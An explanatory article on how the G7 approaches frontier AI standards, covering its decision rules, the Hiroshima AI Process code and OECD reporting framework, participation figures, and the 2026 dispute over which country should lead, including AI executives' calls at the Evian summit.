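# Frontier AI standards in the G7 and the question of which country should lead

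## How the G7 works and what a frontier AI standard is

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Members say they want common rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but they disagree about who should organise the work. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build such models, asked the G7 leaders to form a US-led coalition. France, which holds the G7 presidency in 2026, wanted a high-level group inside the G7. Canada has proposed a new international board, and Britain hopes for an agreement in the larger G20. The US government declined the French plan in the autumn. An unnamed White House official called the plan vaguely defined and a source of needless bureaucracy, according to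 UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which summarises reporting by Politico Europe.

### How the G7 reaches a decision

The G7 grew out of the 1973 oil embargo as a forum for the richest nations to discuss economic crises, and it took on political questions in the 1980s. It has no treaty, permanent secretariat or legal status. A different member holds the presidency each year. The European Union attends every summit but never presides because it is a bloc rather than a single nation, as The Straits Times' *What is the G-7 and what's on the agenda* explains.

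The G7 has no permanent staff, so it depends heavily on the country that chairs it. That government hosts the meetings, proposes the agenda, circulates draft texts and decides which outsiders to invite. Each leader appoints a personal representative, called a sherpa, and the sherpas negotiate the leaders' texts in the months before a summit.

The G20, a larger group of 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, works in much the same way, and its American presidency of 2026 suggests how much power a chair can have. The US government cut the agenda to three economic themes, the first of which is removing regulatory burdens, according to Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. President Donald Trump also announced that South Africa, a full member, would not be welcome at the Miami summit, as SAIIA's *The US G20 Presidency* notes. NE Global's *Washington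 takes the reins of the G20 for 2026* lists the participants in the December 2025 sherpa meeting, and South Africa is not among them.

France has used the same powers more gently. When it called the G7 digital ministers to an online meeting on 20 October 2026, it invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the session on protecting minors. It limited the session on AI security to the G7 and the OECD, which supplies the group with research. These details come from *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), which is based on the Japanese government's provisional translation of the French text.

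Below the leaders, ministers meet in separate tracks: finance, foreign affairs, digital policy and so on. Their texts can feed into the summit. The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026, for instance, served as a preparatory document for the leaders' meeting at Evian in June. Frontier AI cuts across the tracks, and several groups have a piece of it. In May the finance ministers and central bank governors discussed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find flaws in software, and agreed to exchange more information, as Japan's finance minister reported in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). In October the French presidency listed four existing channels:

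- the digital and technology working group;
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies;
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors;
- the Ise-Shima cyber group, which belongs to the foreign affairs track.

A serious incident with a frontier model could concern all four at once, which is one reason why France wanted a group above them.

The G7 takes no votes. It issues a joint text only when every government accepts the wording, so any one of them can hold out for something weaker. In May the main sticking point with the United States was AI's energy use. The final declaration does mention the pressure on electricity grids, but the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, conceded that it was "very ambitious" to imagine strong and precise American action, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique*.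 The verbs in the declaration, G7 (2026), reflect the limits of the agreement. The ministers "commend" the revised reporting scheme for AI developers, which all of them support, but they only "note" the French presidency's own survey of energy and resource use, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

Even a strongly worded G7 text creates no legal duty. The G7 has no court or inspectors, and it cannot fine a member that breaks a promise. Its expert groups word their statements accordingly. For example, the AI statement from the G7 CEG (2025), the group of financial cyber experts listed above, "encourages" governments to monitor developments and address new risks.

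### Joint statements and chair's statements

The May declaration begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", which makes it a joint statement. All the participating governments endorse every sentence, and anyone can later cite the text against a minister who acts contrary to it. A chair's statement is the presidency's own summary of a meeting, and the other governments have not approved it and are not committed to it.

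France had hoped for a joint statement in the autumn. On 4 November (Molierac, 2026, *Souveraineté et emplois*), Le Hénanff told the French Senate that she had sought commitments to the high-level group at two ministerial meetings, in September and October. UA.News reports that the US government was not ready to sign with the other six and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. France therefore published a chair's statement.

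A hasty reader could mistake it for an agreement. In the version that 春夏冬 describes, it is the French presidency that recognises the risks of frontier models as global in nature. The members "were able to consider" several ways of coordinating better, and the high-level group is one option among them. So the text is good evidence that the governments discussed the group, and no evidence that any of them, apart from France, agreed to create it. The G20 has used the same device. Its digital ministers and its AI task force both ended their 2025 meetings with chair's statements, which MIC's *Results of the G20 Digital Economy Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) lists. (MIC is Japan's communications ministry.)

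### The presidencies of 2026 and 2027

| Group | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | France (summit in Evian, 15–17 June) | United States |
| G20 | United States (summit in Miami, December) | United Kingdom (summit in Manchester, 27–28 November) |

The G7 presidency follows the calendar year, while the G20 presidency changes hands in December. The United States took the G20 chair on 1 December 2025 (US Department of State, *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20*, 2025), and Britain takes over in December 2026 (Bloomberg, *UK Confirms Burnham's Former Fiefdom of Manchester to Host G20*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* gives the dates of the Manchester summit. G7 ministers welcomed the coming American presidency of their own group at the end of their May declaration.

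The order of presidencies matters to the dispute because Le Hénanff intends to reopen the talks in December, the last month in which France sets the G7's agenda. After that, the government that declined her plan sets it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, will meanwhile chair the G20, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. The G20 includes China and Russia, so he will need agreement from a broader group, which will be harder to reach.

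### Four things that go by the name of standard

Governments that call for "common standards" may have different documents in mind. A frontier AI standard, in the broad sense, is any shared rule on how developers test, secure, report on or release the most capable models. Four kinds of document fit that description, and different people can make each one binding.

**Technical specifications** set out what a product or its documentation must contain. The G7 has produced one called the Minimum Elements of an SBOM for AI. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists the components in a piece of software. If someone discovers a flaw in one component, users can check the list to see whether their software contains it. A cybersecurity policy text published by Cybersecitalia (2026) recommends these minimum elements only "as appropriate", as one aid to reducing risk. A legislature or regulator could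 require every seller to supply such a list, and a large customer could demand it by contract.

**Test methods** specify how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same model get comparable answers. To measure how well a model can break into computer systems, testers have to decide which tasks to set it, which tools to allow, how many attempts to count and what counts as success. Changing any of these may change the score. In May the G7 ministers promised only to begin discussions on making risk assessments comparable, with help from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of those bodies, plans to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near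 'Tipping Point'*. A test becomes compulsory when a government requires developers to pass it, or at least take it, before they release a model. Burnham has so far only offered companies the institute's help and asked them to be open.

**Codes of conduct** describe how a developer should behave. The G7 drew up its own code in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Lawfare notes that it heavily emphasizes reducing risk, including through investment in safety research and evaluations for models that could replicate themselves. The code is voluntary, but a parliament could make any of its clauses legally binding on companies within its jurisdiction.

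**Access rules** determine who may use a model. In June 2026 the US government barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the country, from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by suspending the models for every customer (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Fortune (2026) describes the measure as export controls. The order was binding immediately because the US government has direct authority over American companies, but it was one country's decision and not yet a shared standard. The "trusted partners" scheme that the leaders discussed at Evian would give chosen countries or companies access to restricted American models. It could become a shared standard if the members agreed on how to choose the partners.

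### How a voluntary text gains force

Most of what the G7 produces is voluntary, but voluntary texts can acquire teeth later, usually because some other authority picks them up.

National law is the most direct way. A government can copy an international text into its statutes or require companies to comply with it. Legislators don't have to wait for the G7. California and New York already have similar laws on the transparency of developers' safety practices, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The British government wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The drawback is that a delay in the international talks also delays the domestic law.

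Governments can also influence AI companies as customers. In May, Japan presented its guideline for buying and using generative AI in public administration to the G7 as a possible model for others, according to SamSearch's *Japan Sets New Standards for Secure AI Procurement at G7 Meeting*, a notice for government contractors. According to the ministers' declaration, private firms could also refer to such guidelines. A supplier that has changed its product to win a public contract may well sell the same version to everyone else. But a supplier will make the change only if the contract is worth the effort, and a small state has little bargaining power with the largest AI companies.

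Market access puts more pressure on a company. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must prove compliance some other way or risk losing the European market. Many in the American industry object to this. In September 2026, Elon Musk answered a question from the White House science official Michael Kratsios by saying that new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal", and he named the EU as the bad example (Axios, 2026).

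The G7 itself has relied on publicity. Developers that take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework answer a common set of questions about how they handle risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in the revised version of October 2026, according to 春夏冬. Rivals, customers and journalists can compare the reports and see who has not sent one, but a company that reports badly faces embarrassment at most. The growth shows that companies are willing to report, but not that any of them has changed how it builds its models.

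### The organisations behind the standards

The G7 writes few detailed standards itself. In the October chair's statement, France pointed to the work of existing bodies, including ISO/IEC, ETSI, CEN-CENELEC and the OECD.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI has produced standards including ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. China takes part in both bodies, so an ISO/IEC specification reaches further than a G7 text, but the G7 countries cannot settle its contents among themselves.

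ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, lets companies join directly, including those from outside Europe. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, work through national standards bodies. The European Commission can ask all three to write standards that support EU law, and it has asked CEN and CENELEC to do so for the AI Act. This gives their technical committees an influence over market access that few voluntary bodies have.

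All seven G7 countries belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Unlike the G7, the OECD has a permanent staff, and it keeps working when the G7 presidency changes hands. The ministers called it their "knowledge partner" in the declaration of their December 2025 meeting in Montréal (G7, 2025). For the French presidency, it wrote a discussion paper on open AI models and helped build a tool that small firms can use to assess their readiness for AI. It also supports the Hiroshima reports. The OECD gathers and compares information but does not license frontier models, and the AI security institutes and developers do the hands-on testing.

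### Three meanings of "lead"

Much of the argument over which country should lead comes from the word itself, which covers at least three different jobs.

One way to lead is to convene. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain was ready to lead the work on international AI standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker". A convener picks the time, the guests and the first draft, but cannot make anyone sign, as France found out in October.

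Another way to lead is to write the rules. At the end of the Evian summit, President Emmanuel Macron promised a platform on which a few democracies would define common standards by September, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. Good rules take technical staff, and a country's size is a poor guide to its technical capacity. The Associated Press reports that the American government's testing and standards centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A country can also lead by having written the text that everyone already uses. 春夏冬 argues that Japan gains when the G7 builds on existing work, because the Hiroshima framework then stays in place, whereas a new institution would reopen the contest over design and control.

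The remaining job is to control access to the technology, where the United States is far ahead of its G7 partners. It can cut off a model that an American company runs without a meeting or consensus. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that this could leave Europe, Canada and others "in an extremely vulnerable position". Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron replied to the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if they might switch it off at any moment. A government that controls access therefore has leverage over its allies, but they have a reason to look for other suppliers each time it uses that leverage.

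The United States can already offer or withhold its companies' models. When it takes over the G7 chair in January 2027, it will also be able to set the agenda, but a joint statement on standards will still need the consent of the other six members.

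## The G7's first AI efforts: the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima process

The United States had turned down a G7 body for AI once before. In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States stayed out until May 2020, and by then the project had become the Global Partnership on AI. The G7's next attempt was the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023. Its reporting framework is the closest thing the G7 has to a shared frontier AI standard. The largest American developers have taken part, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside the companies to check their answers.

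### The Global Partnership on AI

Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said the G7 would establish the panel to help with the ethical concerns AI would raise. The panel was modeled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. The climate panel's scientists assess published research so that governments can at least argue from the same facts, but the panel has no regulatory role. The two sponsors were well placed to promote the idea because Canada chaired the G7 in 2018 and France in 2019.

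Even so, at the Biarritz summit in August 2019 the members made only a loose promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work" on AI, share research and bring international initiatives together. This promise was easy to keep, and the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave full marks for compliance to Germany, Italy and Japan, among others.

By early 2020 the panel had its new name and the support of six G7 members. A longer extract of the WIRED article, in a mailing from the Dutch government's Rijksoverheid, gives the arguments on both sides. Supporters thought the partnership would inform governments about AI and help them agree on limits to certain uses, such as AI projects for controlling citizens. The White House called it unnecessary bureaucracy that might slow AI development through too much caution. American officials also feared for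 their technology companies, although The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) pointed out that the partnership could not regulate private firms and its recommendations would not be binding. Their fear makes more sense as a worry about later regulation, because governments that have agreed on a list of unacceptable uses can then write it into law.

The United States reversed its position on 28 May 2020, when the G7's technology ministers met online and launched the partnership with all seven countries as members, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, mainly cited China to explain the decision. He told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties.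 He added that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, as Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* reports. France's digital minister, Cédric O, had already warned Washington that an American refusal would help China.

Kratsios also defended the decision in a newspaper commentary. According to FedScoop, he compared membership with two other international efforts, the Prague Proposals on 5G security and the Blue Dot Network for infrastructure projects. In this view, the partnership was a group of like-minded countries and no longer a threat to American companies. China may not have been the only reason for the American decision. Global Government Forum notes that negotiations came first, so the terms offered may also have mattered.

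The partnership became a forum for research and advice, and it did not specify what developers should do before releasing a model. It asked its members to follow the OECD's AI principles, as ETCentric's *U.S. Joins Global Partnership on AI to Check China's Power* explains. Experts from government, business, universities and civil society worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation. In the first months of the pandemic, the members also planned to share good practice on internet connections for remote work, telemedicine and distance learning.

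In 2024 the members merged the partnership into the OECD's AI work. It kept its name, and the OECD secretariat now supports its projects, which include tracking national AI policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, and studying AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Another project is to get more organisations to take part in the Hiroshima reports. In May 2026 the G7 ministers credited the growth of those reports to the OECD's support "through the Global Partnership on AI".

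The dispute of 2026 closely resembles this earlier one. The White House has again complained of needless bureaucracy, and the American official is the same. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the French government's press file for the May meeting of digital ministers, lists Kratsios, now the president's science adviser, as the US participant. Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, could take some comfort from this history, because the first American refusal lasted only about a year and a half. But France is asking for a bigger concession than Washington made in 2020, when it agreed to join a research forum that required nothing of American companies. France's high-level group would deal with tests of frontier models and with incidents, and much of the information would have to come from American developers.

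### The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

Japan took over the G7 presidency in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release had made generative AI an issue for heads of government. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for the technology. On 30 October, the G7 released guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December, the digital ministers added principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI. These dates come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that belongs to the process's circle of supporters.

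The principles for developers and the code have the same eleven points, but the code goes into more detail about what a developer should do.

Developers should look for risks while they are building a model and reduce those they find. They should test it by methods such as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that copy themselves. Developers should also secure the model against theft and take care with personal data and copyrighted material in its training data. When they release it, they should publish an account of what it can do, where it fails and which uses are inappropriate.

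After release, developers should keep watching for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse, and deal with them. They should share what they learn with other companies, governments and researchers. Under the other points, which are not tied to a release date, companies should have a policy for managing risk and disclose it, help users recognise AI-generated content, invest in safety research, support technical standards, and use AI on global problems such as climate change and disease.

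The code leaves the hardest decision, whether to release a model, to the company. It sets no test score above which a developer must withhold a model and no deadline for reporting an incident. Two companies could follow it in good faith, and one might release a model that the other would have withheld. This looseness made it easier for seven governments with different laws to agree, but it means outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken the code.

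### Friends abroad and a way to monitor the code

In 2024 Japan sought support outside the G7. On 2 May its prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting, with the support of 49 countries and regions, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By August 2026 the group had grown to 69 countries and the European Union, 春夏冬 reports. A separate Partners' Community for companies and international organisations had 52 members by October.

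A government that joins the Friends Group declares its support for the process but takes on no duty to legislate. In March 2026 the members announced a modest action plan for the following year. It includes workshops on the reporting framework and a study, with Singapore, of how the framework fits with national rules, according to *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan has gained wide diplomatic backing for its text, but as 春夏冬 points out, adding more governments to the group doesn't by itself lead any developer to file a report.

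Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, took up the question of whether anyone was applying the code. In March, at Trento, the ministers decided to develop ways of monitoring it, and the G7's digital working group asked the OECD for help, as *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries and opened the final version on 7 February 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that committed to taking part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

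The OECD says that being on its list is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD also says, on the website where it publishes the developers' reports, that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

### One developer's answers

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. Most were open questions with no page limit, and companies could decide for themselves whether to write about one model or about the whole firm. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the reports for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

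Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was part of the first round, in April of that year. Of its 39 answers, 32 only direct the reader to other Anthropic pages, mostly to a website called the Transparency Hub.

| Section of the questionnaire | Questions | What Anthropic answered |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | "Yes" to using incident reports; seven referrals to other pages |
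| Managing risks and information security | 8 | Eight referrals |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | A document on each new model at its release; four referrals |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | The company's legal form, staff training and an information-sharing agreement; five referrals |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 2 | Reminders to users that they are dealing with an AI; one referral |
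| Safety research | 4 | Four referrals |
| Benefits to society | 4 | A remark on how it aligns its models with human values; three referrals |

For example, the OECD asked how the organisation tests a model to decide whether it is fit to move beyond development. Anthropic replied only with the title of one section of its Transparency Hub, "Internal and External Risk Assessments". A five-part question on security covers the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the frequency of security reviews, and whether the company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Anthropic answered all five parts with two section titles.

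A few replies contain facts. Anthropic states that it is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company with a stated social purpose. All its staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after, and they also learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. As a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, it has signed an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. With each release, it publishes either a system card, which is a technical report on a model's abilities and tests, or an addendum to an earlier card.

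Outsiders can check some of this. The company's legal form is public record. Anyone can see whether a new model comes with a system card, or whether the sign-up page has a reminder that Claude is an AI. Readers can also follow the links and compare the policies there with the code.

Readers have to take the rest on trust. They cannot tell from the report whether every employee attended the training, whether the defences against insiders work, or how often Anthropic has passed on a warning to a competitor. The report refers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contains test results, but Anthropic decided which tests to describe. The report also links to pages on Anthropic's website, which the company can edit at any time. Someone who follows a link in the 2025 report a year later may find different text, and will struggle to establish what the company was claiming when it filed.

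Anthropic's approach was not unusual. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the 24 reports they examined relied heavily on links. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Amazon's at 23 pages, Hitachi's at 18 and that of Abeja, a medium-sized Japanese firm, at 10. Smaller organisations tended to answer more directly because they had less published material to link to. Large developers under heavy public scrutiny could have given more detail but sometimes gave less. They may have seen little reason to repeat themselves for the OECD, and a link does lead to a longer document. But links defeat the purpose of a common questionnaire, which is to let readers compare the answers.

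### Canada's turn to adoption

While the first reports were appearing, the G7 was turning its attention to getting more businesses to use AI. Canada held the presidency in 2025, and at the Kananaskis summit in June the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" with a roadmap for adoption. The roadmap describes the Hiroshima process as a means to "foster trust", in a passage that CAIDP quotes.

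The ministers continued in this direction in Montréal in December. The AI section of the G7 declaration is headed "Artificial Intelligence for Growth". Canada launched a blueprint for AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms, and a toolkit to help them use AI responsibly. A new network of officials had meanwhile run short joint projects to solve problems with AI in public services, and was compiling a catalogue of software that governments could share. Ministers also planned to support opportunities for students with AI skills to work with businesses.

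The Montréal text does not mention frontier models. The ministers recognised the reporting framework's role and "the interest in its continued uptake". They encouraged the OECD to make it easier to take part and to help readers understand the reports, but said nothing about checking the reports.

Canada was not solely responsible for this shift. The French press file dates it to the period after 2023 and 2024, when international discussions moved towards innovation once governments had agreed that AI safety mattered. Italy's presidency had already produced findings on how companies adopt AI. Safety and adoption can support each other, because a firm is more likely to buy a system it trusts. But a small manufacturer choosing a chatbot needs quite different information from a government assessing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The 2025 texts deal almost entirely with the manufacturer's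 needs. In 2026, France made safe AI the first of its four digital priorities but kept the help for small firms.

### From 19 reports to 31

The interest in small firms also shaped the questionnaire. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 at a technology industry event in Paris. It has the same seven sections but combines multiple-choice questions with written answers, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要* explains. In the first version, organisations answered the opening question, on how they classify risks, in an empty box. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, they tick statements from a list, including one about keeping an internal classification. The form also distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them, and those that only use them, so that each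 can focus on the relevant questions.

The new answers should be easier to compare, but they will be no easier to verify, because ticking a box requires no more proof than writing a sentence.

The figures on participation are confusing, partly because people have counted two different things:

| Date | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | Organisations in the first round |
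| June 2025 | 20 | Organisations that had reported so far |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | The same |
| 1 May 2026 | 25 | The same |
| 28 May 2026 | More than 50 | Pledges to report under version 2.0 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | Organisations with published answers under version 2.0 |

The pledges explain a report by Tunisie Focus, citing Le Monde, that the May ministers' meeting had enabled 56 new companies to join the Hiroshima process, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had promised to complete a report using the new form, but they had not yet done so. At least 15 of the 55 organisations on the OECD's list were not new, including OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, because they had reported under the first version. Google had as well.

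At least 20 of the organisations that made the pledge in May had not reported by 2 October, and the number is higher if some of the reports came from organisations that had not pledged. The OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review. But it accepts reports at any time, so some of the missing ones may just be late.

The rise from 19 to 31 could have happened without any additional developer of the most capable models joining, because Version 2.0 is meant for a much wider range of organisations. The list of pledges includes the Paris public transport operator RATP, the online fashion retailer Zalando and a school, Fayston Preparatory School. It also includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Anthropic.

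Participation is also uneven across countries. Nine of the 24 organisations in the Brookings study came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and the other four came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Britain, France and Italy, three of the seven governments behind the code, had no organisation in the study. The Paris pledges include many French companies, which should partly correct this. Japan supplied seven organisations in the first round and seven again in October, and 春夏冬 concludes that the growth came from other countries.

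### Whether the reports change what companies do

Three studies have looked at the first round. OECD (2025) analysed 20 reports and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, the OECD's summary of the same analysis, went further and described "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The OECD runs the framework, so it has an interest in a favourable result, and its analysis relied on what companies chose to write about themselves.

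Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants, most of them Japanese and four American. Bogen and colleagues report that the companies had joined for various reasons, and that the researchers met objections when they suggested scoring or ranking the reports. The objections are understandable, since a company that volunteers for a ranking may come last, and they suggest that grading the reports would attract fewer volunteers.

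The Brookings study is the broadest of the three. It draws on the 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed the framework, worked for major developers or represented civil society. It found that reporting can help a company internally, because staff have to settle who is responsible for what, gather scattered policies in one place and identify gaps. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications likewise says in its *Reporting Framework* that participants valued the exercise for internal coordination.

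This is the best evidence that the framework has had an effect, but it is thin and comes largely from the participants' own accounts. None of the three studies compared a company's practices before and after it began reporting, or compared participants with similar companies that stayed out, so they cannot show whether reporting changed conduct. Other factors also affect how companies behave. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies emphasised EU legislation in their reports as an influence on how they govern AI. A developer that improves its testing because of the AI Act may well describe the improvement in its Hiroshima report, and a reader could then wrongly attribute it to the voluntary code.

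Critics object mainly to the lack of outside checks. Bogen and colleagues call most of the answers high-level and "difficult to verify". Companies often failed to distinguish existing practices from planned or experimental ones. They described their testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or other results showing whether they worked. CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability. But in June 2025 it told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law. A contributor to *G7 France*, a publication for the Evian summit, suggested that the leaders could make compatible reporting frameworks mandatory for high-risk AI.

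Defenders reply that the framework is meant to spread good practice and allow comparison, and that the OECD never set out to judge how well a company's safety measures work. Its flexible form also lets a start-up and a global cloud provider take part in the same scheme, which an expensive audit might prevent. Elham Tabassi, who co-wrote the Brookings study, called such reporting "a credible mechanism for demonstrating responsible AI practice" at the launch event (transcript in Brookings 2026). The OECD goes further in the title of its piece *The HAIP reporting framework feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*.

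The defence is reasonable for learning. A safety manager at a smaller firm can read how Microsoft or NEC organises its testing and adopt what seems useful, even if the account is somewhat flattering. The defence is much weaker when somebody has to rely on the answers. A hospital choosing a supplier, or a government deciding whether a model is safe to release, needs to know whether the tests took place and what the results were. Tabassi's use of the word "credible" is hard to reconcile with her own study's finding about verification.

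Bogen and colleagues want each report to state which parts an independent auditor has examined, who did the audit and when, and what the auditor found. Companies could still file without an audit, but readers would be able to see which reports had been audited. The study also suggests that governments in the Friends Group, and other large buyers, count a good report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts. This would give companies a commercial reason to take part, but also a stronger reason to exaggerate, which makes the information about audits more important. For now, the safeguard is the company's own word. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations had to attest that their information was accurate "to the best of their knowledge".

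## The call for a US-led coalition at the Evian summit

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Evian summit, the heads of three leading AI developers told the G7 leaders over lunch that governments should take a larger role in governing AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly called for a US-led coalition. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum, and in the excerpts of his speech that OpenAI released, he did not say which country should lead it. The G7 leaders discussed these ideas but included none of them in the statements they adopted.

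### Who was at the lunch

Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counted it as only the second formal session G7 leaders had held with business people during a summit. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Journalists could not attend, and the talks lasted more than two hours.

Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) also lists Emmanuel Macron, Mark Carney of Canada, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, as participants. Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission. Some guest countries, including Egypt and South Korea, also took part.

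The American executives at the summit were Alexandr Wang of Meta, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the heads of the three developers. Companies from every other G7 country also attended: Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. The National (2026) reported 12 invitations, including one to the Indian firm Sarvam AI, while POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported 11 executives in the room.

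*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. They had a new reason to worry, because five days earlier the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Trump sat opposite Amodei, and Altman and Hassabis were also at the table, but according to Mistral's chief, Arthur Mensch, nobody raised the restriction "head-on". Mensch told POLITICO that they approached it by discussing the interdependence of supply chains.

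### What Amodei and Hassabis proposed

CNBC reported the call for a US-led coalition on the day of the lunch. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) attributes CNBC's account to two anonymous people with knowledge of the discussions. Neither company commented at first, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. Many other outlets, including The Indian Express and Quartz (2026), then repeated the story. They relied on CNBC's report, so their articles add little to the evidence.

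The evidence is better for Hassabis. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed key remarks by all three men, including his call for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would "ideally" work in close cooperation with "the international democratic community". The word "ideally" leaves open how much say the other democracies would have.

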